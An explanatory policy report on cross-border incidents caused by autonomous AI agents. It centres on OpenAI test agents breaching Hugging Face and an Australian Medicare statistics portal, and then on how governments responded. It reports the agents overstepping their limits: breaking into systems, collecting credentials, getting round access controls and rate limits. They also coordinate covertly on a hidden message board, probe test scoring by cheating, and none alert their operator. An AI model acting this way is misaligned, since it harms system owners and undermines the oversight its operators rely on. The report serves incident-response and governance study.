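# Who responds when an autonomous AI agent causes an incident across borders

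## What a cross-border AI agent incident is and which countries it involves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on computers and websites, with little or no human direction. For example, an agent asked for a table of trade figures might open web pages, write and run small programs, fill in forms, and try another route when one fails. Companies sell agents to customers, and they also run thousands of them on practice tasks to train a new model or measure what it can do. Most of the known incidents from 2026 seem to have begun during these practice tasks, with no customer involved.

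An AI agent incident occurs when an agent enters, damages, disrupts or misuses systems it had no permission to use, or seriously tries to. Opening public web pages does not count, even in large numbers, though continuing after a site has refused access may well.

The operator is the company or person running the agent when the incident happens, whether or not they built the model inside it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that its research system had taken "unsanctioned" actions over the internet, some directed at real people. CyberScoop reported that the models under test included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The operator was therefore a British public body running models built by American companies.

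Notification is a formal warning to an authority or a victim that an incident has happened, with the facts known so far. A hospital whose computers an agent has entered should be told directly, even if a blog post contains the same facts. Containment means stopping the agent and preventing further spread or damage by ending its runs, cancelling the passwords it collected, and blocking the route it used to get in.

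### Home, host and affected states

Suppose a company in country A runs an agent. The agent works from rented servers in country B and from there enters a hospital's computers in country C.

Country A is the home state, where the operator is based and regulators can reach it. Country B is the host state, because the agent runs on servers there or passes through its networks. Country C is the affected state, whose systems the agent enters or whose systems, institutions or people it harms. Each government has powers or access that the other two lack. A can order the company to stop and hand over its records, and B can have the servers disconnected. The damaged machines are in C, as are the patients who may need a warning.

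One country can hold several of these roles. If a company in A rents its servers there, A is both the home and the host state, and if the hospital is also in A, the incident does not cross a border. Several countries can also share a role. If an agent routes its traffic through services in five countries, all five are host states, and some of them may never learn of it.

### What separates it from an ordinary hack

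An AI agent can break into a system without anyone having wanted it to, whereas in an ordinary break-in a person picked the target and investigators look for that person. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of the best-documented case so far, describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". Marcus Hutchins, a security expert but not a lawyer, explained the legal difficulty in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He said the offence is knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI might not have intended to attack this particular victim.

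Some incidents are deliberate attacks. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes a single operator who sent agents against more than 1,200 websites from 25 September, chiefly online stores in the United States, Canada, Japan and elsewhere. Police can treat such an attack much like any other burglary committed with new tools. Unintended incidents fit their methods less well, because there may be no culprit to find, only a company that has lost control of a process.

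That company also has the best evidence. The operator of an agent usually holds a record of every command the agent ran, often with its written reasoning, and can switch the agent off. A victim sees only its own side of the traffic. The evidence and the quickest means of containment are therefore in the home state, with the party that has the most to lose from disclosure.

But a company can have the records without understanding them. In late May 2026, one OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related fault on 5 July did not understand what those messages meant, by OpenAI's own account, and testing resumed.

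An operator can also run thousands of copies of one model at once, while a human gang of that size would take months to recruit. If the copies find a way to communicate, they can all use what any one of them discovers.

The victim may not notice the incident. An agent looking for a statistic makes no ransom demand, and its visits can look like ordinary traffic or come through a third party's web service. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September about a June breach involving the country's Medicare data, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). The country's own cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), had already published a notice on 24 July about the risks of AI agents, with a break-in at an American company as its example.

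### The law in outline

Police and regulators normally act only on their own territory. The police of country C cannot search the operator's office in A or order its engineers to end a run. They have to ask the authorities in A to do that, and the authorities in B to act on the servers there.

Treaties bind the states that join them. A treaty could oblige A to warn C, but it would not by itself oblige a company in A to report anything. A would have to pass its own law to do that. Companies' duties come mostly from national law, or in Europe from EU law, and they differ between countries. It helps to check whether a claimed duty to report an incident is one that a government owes to another government or one that a company owes to its regulator.

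Health and shipping law already divide this kind of work between countries. The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the World Health Organization's binding rules on detecting, reporting and responding to health events that may cross borders. In shipping, the flag state, where a ship is registered, has the main duty to regulate it. The port state, whose port the ship enters, may inspect the ship, detain it or set conditions.

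### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform on which researchers store and share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. It ran them with reduced safeguards to see their full ability. It intended the agents to work without contact with each other or open access to the internet.

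The best figures on what happened next come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reviewing the records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

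The agents divided the work, and some gave orders to the rest. Only a few considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

Why the agents did it is a little less clear than the early accounts suggested. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were trying to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had been given impossible tasks, had already worked out the expected answers by cheating, and assumed that the scoring would check how they had got them. The scoring did not check this, so by OpenAI's account the attack did not raise their scores.

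By 12 July the agents had administrator-level control over several clusters of Hugging Face's computers. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and collected credentials for its databases, code repositories, messaging platform and cloud accounts. They also obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering would have been far worse, because the damage could have spread to anyone who installed them.

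In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had also entered four accounts at four other online services, using credentials exposed on the internet. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read the contents of the remaining two. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The break-in was discovered twice, once at the target and once at the source. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, caught the intrusion in the week of 13 July. The company shut the agents out, reported the matter to law enforcement and went public on 16 July. From more than 17,000 recorded events, it could tell that an autonomous agent system had done the work, but not whose system it was. Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether that model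 ran on a company's service or was one that anybody can download.

An alarm alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July. The company began stopping the test runs that day, eight days after the attack's busiest day, and later deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible. Its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and it had notified Hugging Face and the public by 21 July. Hugging Face had to carry out the urgent containment alone, without knowing whom to call.

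Attribution is firmer in this case than in any other because the operator admitted its role and outsiders read the logs. But the outside inquiry mainly covered 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public material. There was also so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which METR itself says are often unreliable.

The Hugging Face incident, however, is a weak test of international response. Both companies are American, so the United States was both the home state and the main affected state. OpenAI's timeline mentions Hugging Face machines in four regions but names no countries, so any other host states are not publicly known. Over the following months, outsiders found incidents that plainly crossed borders, but the evidence for them is thinner.

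### What outside researchers found

The agents had used public web services as intermediaries, and some of those services keep open records. In September, researchers without access to OpenAI's logs began searching those records. Most of the traffic they found came from agents that seem to have been looking up facts, often obscure official statistics. Very little of it involved a break-in, and headlines about dozens of hacked websites conflate break-ins with failed attempts and heavy collection of public data.

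Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, claims that agents got into staging environments, the unfinished copies of websites on which developers try out changes. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) bases this finding on 48 hours spent examining public records. The company's better-known figure, 55, is the number of websites from which agents took data between March and 20 September, including the FBI's crime data explorer and the sites of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. The figure should not be read as a count of break-ins, because most of the data was public, as Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*.

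Majid and colleagues add that some of the agents' methods erased records or left them out of reach, so no one can rule out from public information that the agents accessed sensitive data. That warning is fair, but it isn't evidence that they did. When Smalley wrote on 1 October, no outside expert had confirmed the findings. OpenAI had replied that it was investigating and that much of the activity was routine research on public information, but this did not confirm each site on the list. The link to OpenAI is plausible for the activity as a whole, but weaker for any single website on the list.

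Most of the failed attempts come from the work of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, identified three targets:

- the University of New Mexico's digital library, on 25 and 26 May;
- Data USA, a free service that pools American government statistics, on 28 May;
- the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, on 20 and 21 June.

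In each case the agents had an ordinary look-up task and tried hacking when the normal route failed. None of the attempts appears to have worked, though the records are incomplete. Cable and colleagues tie the Australian and Data USA attempts, but not directly the New Mexico one, to a group of agents that had shared notes on obscure wikis. OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. Nolan's article connects the Australian attempt to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the Transluce report attributes it to the wiki group, whose activity ended on 22 June, more than two weeks before the Hugging Face attack began.

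A week later, Transluce published two more failed attempts. On 17 June, agents sent over 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on civil rights in schools, including one crude attempt to get past its filters. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that more than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". The tag may indicate where the requests came from, but anyone can add one. The department told reporters it had found no effect on its website or databases.

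The other target was Library and Archives Canada, the federal archive. On 28 May and 9 June it received 899 requests connected with divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of these carried an attack. Cable and colleagues do not attribute these attempts to OpenAI with confidence, because the only link is that the tactics and dates resemble those of its agents.

The Canadian case comes closest to the pattern of countries A, B and C. The requests reached Canada through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves copies of pages on request. Canada is the affected state, and Portugal is a host state because agents used a public service there in a way its owners never planned. The home state is probably the United States, but that uncertainty would be a problem if Canada wanted to make a formal complaint.

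The rest, and by far the largest part, is heavy collection of public data. The same Transluce report lists agents probing websites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five US states, sometimes against the sites' explicit terms of use. Transluce found no case in which agents obtained non-public information. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that OpenAI confirmed part of this activity, admitting that its agents took public information from the Census Bureau and from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Transluce told them that some of the remaining activity was not clearly attributable to OpenAI.

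Outside the United States, the clearest example is UNCTADstat, the statistics portal of the UN's trade and development body. Between 13 April and 19 June, agents scanned it about 16,500 times looking for public figures on trade and productive capacity. In *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, independent researcher Rowan H-J (2026) rates it "highly likely" that the agents were OpenAI's. Part of the evidence is that 45 of the 54 internet addresses behind UNCTAD-related activity on a small public wiki had also edited one of the wikis that OpenAI's agents are known to have used. The agents had also given some of their pages labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1".

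The researcher's caution is now less necessary. According to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026), the UN body disclosed that OpenAI itself had notified it of the activity, and said that the agents had not compromised confidential information or disrupted the service.

It is arguable whether this was an incident. Riley (2026) notes in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* that the data was public and that the researcher stopped short of calling it hacking. But the portal's traffic limits blocked 82 of the requests, and the agents kept going and found a way around one of its restrictions, which looks like mild misuse. OpenAI's agents also used more than ten websites to leave each other messages. That also looks like mild misuse, and Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) likewise describes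 it as something less than hacking.

The three roles also do not cover the victim in the UN case, UNCTAD, which is based in Geneva but belongs to no country. Switzerland might act as the affected state, or the UN might have to deal with the company directly, which is roughly what happened.

Attribution may well get harder. OpenAI has confirmed enough of its agents' activity for researchers to recognise their patterns of behaviour, but other operators have not done the same. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running list of cases, has two entries from October marked "model and operator unknown". A third names versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok that tried to get past the US Environmental Protection Agency's registration and robot checks during benchmark runs. Whether they succeeded has not been established. Naming the model still does not settle which government to contact. GLM-5.2 is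 an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and the developer's nationality does not indicate where the operator is.

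## The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal, step by step

The fullest public record of a cross-border incident comes from Australia. An agent run by OpenAI in the United States entered an Australian government website in June 2026, and the government heard about it in September. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, Minister for Government Services Katy Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges these messages into a timeline, with some events timed to the minute.

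The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. Anyone can use it to look up figures such as spending under Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Patients' records are kept in other systems.

### What the agent reached

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent ran into repeated blocks but, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put it in *Press conference* (2026), "didn't accept no for an answer". It got into non-public parts of the portal between 4 and 5 am Australian eastern time on 19 June.

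OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), describes what the agent did next. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the apology at length. The agent was looking for the spending figure. It ran commands on the server and wrote files to it, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and looked through the service's source code.

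OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. Australia's Prime Minister said there was no sign of a broader compromise of Services Australia's network, though the forensic investigation was still under way at the time. The portal's purpose is a better reason for confidence than either statement, because a service that publishes statistics holds little other data.

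OpenAI's review turned up activity at three other Australian bodies, none of it as clearly a break-in:

- **The New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research.** A model used the bureau's public crime map and received configuration details, logs and website metadata. It did not access individuals' crime records.
- **The Victorian Department of Health.** Agents queried a reporting system and took configuration data and aggregate survey results. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
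- **The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.** Agents collected statistics that appear to have been public. They also tried to get past access controls, and failed.

Agents probably made attempts at the institute more than once, because the reported dates differ. In Information Age's timeline, an agent failed there shortly before it turned to the Medicare portal on 19 June, but the attempts Transluce found were on 20 and 21 June.

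### The timeline

Two dates in the table come from other sources. The date the minister heard is approximate and based on Albanese's account. The date of Services Australia's first request to OpenAI comes from the Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
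| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the entry by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 14 September | The team begins to check whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
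| About 18 September | The agency informs Gallagher, its minister | 91 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Many accounts date these events a day earlier because they use US time. Eastern Australia was 17 hours ahead of California and 14 hours ahead of New York during these months. The agent entered the portal late in the morning of 18 June in California, the date that both OpenAI and Albanese use. Albanese held his press conference on the afternoon of 23 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly, and Australians read about it on the morning of the 24th.

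The same shift explains a small error in the most common count. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from entry to discovery on 11 August and another 30 to notification, for a total of 84. This count dates the entry and discovery by the American calendar but the notification email by the Australian one. Using one calendar throughout, the second delay was 29 days and the total 83. The difference doesn't matter here, but a law with a deadline of one or two calendar days would have to specify which country's calendar applies.

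### Fifty-four days before anyone noticed

OpenAI was best placed to shorten the first delay, because it was running the agent and could have monitored it. It found the entry only through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the Hugging Face break-in in July and might never have done otherwise. Stone cites a New York Times report that employees had warned OpenAI months before July that it was not monitoring its tests well enough, and that the company ignored them.

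OpenAI has since added monitoring that it says would have detected the Australian activity and paged staff for urgent review (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It has also cut off live internet access in these research environments, where models now see stored copies of web pages. The second change is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on staff understanding an alarm, and OpenAI had failed to understand the agents' messages first noticed in late May.

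Services Australia could also have noticed the breach. An outsider ran commands and left files on its server, but nothing published suggests that anyone at the agency noticed before OpenAI wrote to it. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security says the main lesson is how long both sides took to detect the incident. He is right that both were slow, though OpenAI, as the agent's operator, has less excuse than Services Australia.

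### Another month before the warning

From mid-August, OpenAI alone was responsible for the delay. The company said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. This reasoning has some merit, because a reviewer working through billions of runs will turn up many false alarms, and an agency that receives a vague warning about each one will soon stop reading them.

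But in the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of a specific flaw in a specific government server, and the flaw was still there when Services Australia tested for it in mid-September. For a month, anyone else who found it could have used it, while the agency had no reason to look for it. A few lines identifying the portal and the problem would have been enough for repairs to start, and OpenAI could have sent the history of the agent's task later.

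OpenAI spent a month preparing the email it sent on 10 September, but the email was wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but in its statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have put off changing its passwords.

OpenAI had moved much faster with Hugging Face in July. That break-in was already public, so the company had little to gain by waiting, whereas nobody else knew about the Australian breach.

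OpenAI reported the breach in a five-paragraph email to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Researchers routinely use such inboxes to report flaws in other people's software, and OpenAI's email reads like one of their reports, with an offer of a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI's security team may have simply followed the usual procedure for reporting a flaw. But that procedure is poorly suited to this case, because the company was also reporting its own agent's intrusion into a foreign government's system.

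OpenAI had better contacts. Stone estimates from a commercial directory that the company has about 75 employees in Australia, and notes that it had retained a lobbying firm since July. A senior government figure told him, "They know our phone numbers; it's mad that they didn't use them." Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, earlier in September, and said that Altman did not mention the breach. Marles also said he did not know what Altman knew at the time, so the meeting does not prove concealment. It does suggest that few people inside the company knew about the breach, or that nobody thought it worth raising.

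### Two weeks inside the government

The final delay, from the email to the public announcement, lasted 14 days. When a journalist at the press conference asked Albanese how long the government had taken to get the email out of the public mailbox, he went on to the events of 15 September without giving a figure. The documents tabled two months later show that it took 35 and a half hours.

Services Australia has a cyber security operations centre that works around the clock, but its staff read the public inbox only once a day. They found the email on a Friday afternoon. Checking began on Monday, when Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives what he called "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. Analysts worked through the night, and on Tuesday 15 September the team confirmed the flaw with the help of penetration testers,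 specialists who attack a system to find weaknesses.

The technical response then went reasonably well. Repairs were under way from Monday, and the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which runs the national cyber security centre, on the day it confirmed the flaw. The political and coordinating response was slower. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard four days later, nine days after the email. The coordinator's job is to coordinate agencies in a serious cyber incident, and the institute is the body most likely to have seen at once why an AI company's agent on a government server was more serious than a routine flaw.

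That may explain the gap. The email described a "security vulnerability", and staff handled it as one, which usually means passing it to the people who fix software. If OpenAI had begun by saying that one of its agents had entered the server without permission and might have entered others, someone might have escalated the email sooner.

The longest and strangest delay followed OpenAI's first email, which offered a briefing. Services Australia did not ask the company for details until 22 September, 12 days later. The agency could have telephoned OpenAI on the Friday it read the email. Instead, it spent four days confirming that the flaw existed, and during that time nobody asked the company what else its agent had accessed.

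In the last few days before the announcement, government staff also worried in messages to each other that OpenAI might disclose the breach before Canberra was ready. OpenAI did not, and Albanese announced the breach himself. Two days earlier, Australia had joined 21 other countries in calling for global oversight of AI, and a journalist asked whether he had timed the announcement to support that call. He replied that the government had been ascertaining the facts. The tabled record fits his answer fairly well, since his office had known about the breach for only about four days.

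The announcement came 97 days after entry, and 83 of those days had passed before OpenAI sent its email. The government's share of the delay was only the remaining 14 days, but during some of them it already knew that an intruder had been on its server, which made each day matter more.

### The apology and the objections

Albanese told Altman on the day of the announcement that he objected to both the delay and the manner of the notice. Albanese said Altman accepted the criticism. OpenAI apologised publicly five days later, writing, "We should have shared preliminary findings sooner", and promised to help work out how AI developers and governments should handle such cases.

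On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, which Altman had declined to attend. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". He said OpenAI had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. The company was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so further notices to other countries may follow. Kwon supported making such reports mandatory.

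Dave Orr, head of safeguards at the rival company Anthropic, told the same hearing that his firm would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, so nobody could test that promise there. In July, however, it had disclosed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, which it did not name.

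Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI decided the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". Yet OpenAI's own summary includes attempts to bypass the institute's access controls. The attempts failed, but the institute would surely want to know about them, if only to check that they had failed. OpenAI decided whether to disclose the attempts even though its own agent had made them.

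Albanese was milder after the apology. He told reporters that OpenAI had been very constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Stone, however, found that some officials believed OpenAI had managed them rather than told them the full story.

### Who responded, and who did not

Services Australia acted first, checking the report, repairing the portal and passing the news on. The Australian Signals Directorate helped with the forensic investigation, including the search for other affected systems. On 24 September Albanese set up a taskforce under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). Its other members were Services Australia, the Signals Directorate, the cyber coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and the government's Office of AI. He also referred the matter to parliament's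 joint committee on AI and asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the federal police should investigate.

The taskforce carried out what the government called a rapid review. Albanese released its 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. The Guardian reported that the government had not released the findings behind them at that point, but the department's website now carries PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. About half of its main chapters concern the government's own performance, including how agencies escalate an incident and share information about it. The agencies that had handled the email were also members of the taskforce, which was an obvious weakness in a review of those questions. The emails and text messages became public through a senator's request.

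American authorities seem to have played no part. OpenAI wrote directly to an Australian agency, and Albanese took his complaint to OpenAI's chief executive. It is unclear whether any office in Washington knew of the breach before Albanese spoke. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. At the end of September, OpenAI and five other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The accord might prevent some future breaches, but as Fischer and Presta describe it, it covers the companies' own safeguards, not warnings to other countries.

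The United States, OpenAI's home state, played no part in the response. Australia managed without it because OpenAI admitted the breach and then cooperated. If the company had denied everything or ignored the Prime Minister's call, Australia would have needed American help to get the logs.

### The law planned for 2027

The government intends to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, and Albanese has said that the Medicare case will inform it. The third recommendation is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as well as break-ins by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That headline overstates the commitment, because the government has agreed only to consider such a duty. No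 reporting rule or start date exists yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

A reporting deadline would probably run from the moment a company discovers an incident. A 72-hour limit would have cut the time between discovery and notice from 29 days to at most three, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. A company that monitors its agents badly would discover fewer incidents, so it would have less to report and would break no deadline. To shorten the delay before discovery, the law would also have to require companies to monitor what their agents do on other people's systems, or at least to keep records and review them within a set time.

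The review also seeks options for an offence of "failure to prevent". Australian foreign bribery law already has one, under which a company can be guilty because it lacked adequate procedures to stop the people acting for it from bribing. Applied to AI agents, such an offence would avoid the problem of proving intent. A prosecutor would ask whether the operator had taken proper precautions, and OpenAI's reduced safeguards and thin monitoring in June would be evidence. But the threat of prosecution could give companies a stronger motive to keep quiet, so the offence would work better if they received some credit for prompt reporting.

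Either rule would have to bind a company whose engineers, servers and records may all be abroad. A regulator has some leverage over OpenAI because it has staff and business in Australia, but the next operator may have neither.

### Whom to tell, by when, and at whose cost

OpenAI could plausibly have reported the breach to several agencies. Services Australia could repair the portal, but it could not warn the crime statistics bureau in Sydney or the health department in Melbourne, which belong to state governments. The Australian Signals Directorate could have investigated across all three agencies. It was sensible to tell both Services Australia and the Directorate at once, by telephone and in writing, but an American engineer can hardly be expected to know how Australian government is structured. Australia could make the choice easier by publishing one contact for such incidents and staffing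 it at all hours.

When the operator should report is harder to settle. Kwon's lesson suggests sending a short warning as soon as the operator has good reason to believe that its agent entered a system, and correcting it later. But "good reason" is vague, and it is unclear whether a failed attempt counts. Agencies would receive more notices than they could handle if companies had to report every blocked request, yet the institute would have heard nothing under a rule that covered only confirmed damage. Some laws already set deadlines in hours or days, though for narrower classes of incident.

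Nobody has published the cost of the response. Services Australia's analysts and testers spent days on it, the Australian Signals Directorate ran a forensic investigation, five bodies joined PM&C's taskforce, and a parliamentary committee took evidence. Stone asked officials how much staff time the incident had taken and what other work had to wait, and none could say. He argues that taxpayers may be paying part of the cost of someone else's research. OpenAI has offered support to strengthen Australia's cyber defences, which is useful but does not reimburse agencies for their time. To claim the money as a debt, Australia would need a legal basis and a reliable account of everything the agent did, and OpenAI holds most of the records needed for that account.

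## Deciding whether an incident needs an international response

When Services Australia's security team read OpenAI's email on 11 September, the government had three options. It could treat the break-in as a domestic problem and repair the portal. It could alert other countries so they could check their own systems. Or it could escalate the incident from national handling to international coordination, with several governments working together to stop the agents and gather evidence.

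Someone has to decide early whether an incident needs an international response, often before anyone knows what the agent reached or who was running it. Health officials have had an agreed test for this decision since 2007, but for AI there are only proposals. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by the American research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds in AI companies' published safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

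### The health test

The test is Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*. It is a one-page flowchart. A health official starts with an event that the country's surveillance has picked up and works through these steps:

1. If it is a case of smallpox, polio from wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). One case is enough.
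2. For any other event of possible international concern, the official answers four questions: whether it seriously affects public health, whether it is out of the ordinary, whether there is a real risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a real risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade in response.
3. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO.
4. Otherwise it does not notify at this stage, and the official reassesses when more information arrives.

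Any two yes answers are enough to require notification, so an unusual illness that could cross a border qualifies before it has done serious harm. The official doesn't need to know the cause either. The same rule would help with AI agents, since a victim may not know whose agent was responsible. According to *Global Public Health Security*, the country has 24 hours from the assessment to notify.

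In practice, countries can sometimes consult the WHO informally before making a formal report. Each country must keep an office, its national focal point, reachable at all times for IHR messages. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the British office reports a listed disease within 24 hours of confirmation, but it may discuss a strongly suspected case with the WHO before then. For anything else, its staff make a first judgement with disease experts.

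### A proposed test for AI incidents

The closest equivalent for AI comes from Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. Most of the team belong to a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, a group that researches AI governance. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI law, incident databases and the rules of other fields, such as finance and aviation, and reduced them to eight. An assessor takes these in order:

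1. **Was AI a causal factor?** If it clearly was not, the assessor discards the incident. Doubtful cases stay in while someone investigates.
2. **Is the system in scope?** The framework excludes no field, not even the military.
3. **Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation?** If so, the assessor escalates at once.
4. **Is it part of a pattern?** If so, the assessor adds up the harm from the related incidents and judges them as a group.
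5. **Has harm occurred, and how severe is it?** Harm at Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale means escalation.
6. **Does containing it, or responding to its spread across borders, require international coordination?** The answer can lead to escalation or an alert.
7. **Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?** If so, the assessor escalates.
8. **Was it a near miss that matters elsewhere?** If so, the assessor sends an alert. If not, the incident is discarded.

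Escalation mobilises an international response, while an alert only passes on information or offers support. The company or its government may still need to handle a discarded incident.

Three conditions trigger immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

- An AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The weights of a dangerous model, the numbers that make up the trained system, have leaked and nobody has confirmed containment.
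- The developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or a network of agents.

Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that when an autonomous AI agent causes an incident across borders, there is little time to intervene and no single party can see the whole path from cause to harm.

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, infrastructure damage, financial loss and loss of privacy. Level 3 harm is significant and needs intervention, Level 4 harm is serious and possibly lasting, and Level 5 harm is widespread and possibly irreversible. An incident meets the severity threshold for an international response if it reaches Level 4 for any one kind of harm.

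Less severe incidents go to the cross-border check. The assessor escalates if harm is confirmed in two or more countries. If the harm is still spreading across a border, the assessor escalates when containment needs action in another country or when the harm is irreversible, and otherwise sends an alert. If the harm has stopped spreading, the assessor moves on to the last two criteria.

### How the framework handled ten real incidents

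Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten documented incidents and their variants. Of the ten, five led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to no international action. The framework worked best on severe, self-contained events in which the role of AI was easy to trace. One such event was an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries. The team escalated it because it reached Level 4. It did not meet the condition on lost control, because Anthropic could still shut the campaign down.

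The results are less clear for harm that builds up. In January 2026, users of xAI's Grok made non-consensual sexualised images of real people at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues say this warranted escalation, but they give two different reasons. One passage says the combined harm crosses the severity threshold, while another keeps it at Level 3, below the threshold, and justifies escalation by the spread across countries. If one team can rate the same incident both ways, two governments under pressure could easily disagree about the rating.

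The paper has a similar problem with scope. The team discarded an incident involving military targeting systems because it was military, although their second criterion excludes no field. That should be easy to fix, but before using the framework, governments would need to decide whether it covers military incidents. The team acknowledge that ten incidents are a small sample and that other assessors might judge them differently. They suggest exercises in which officials and companies work through real incidents together.

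They also compared their criteria with two laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models. They found three faults:

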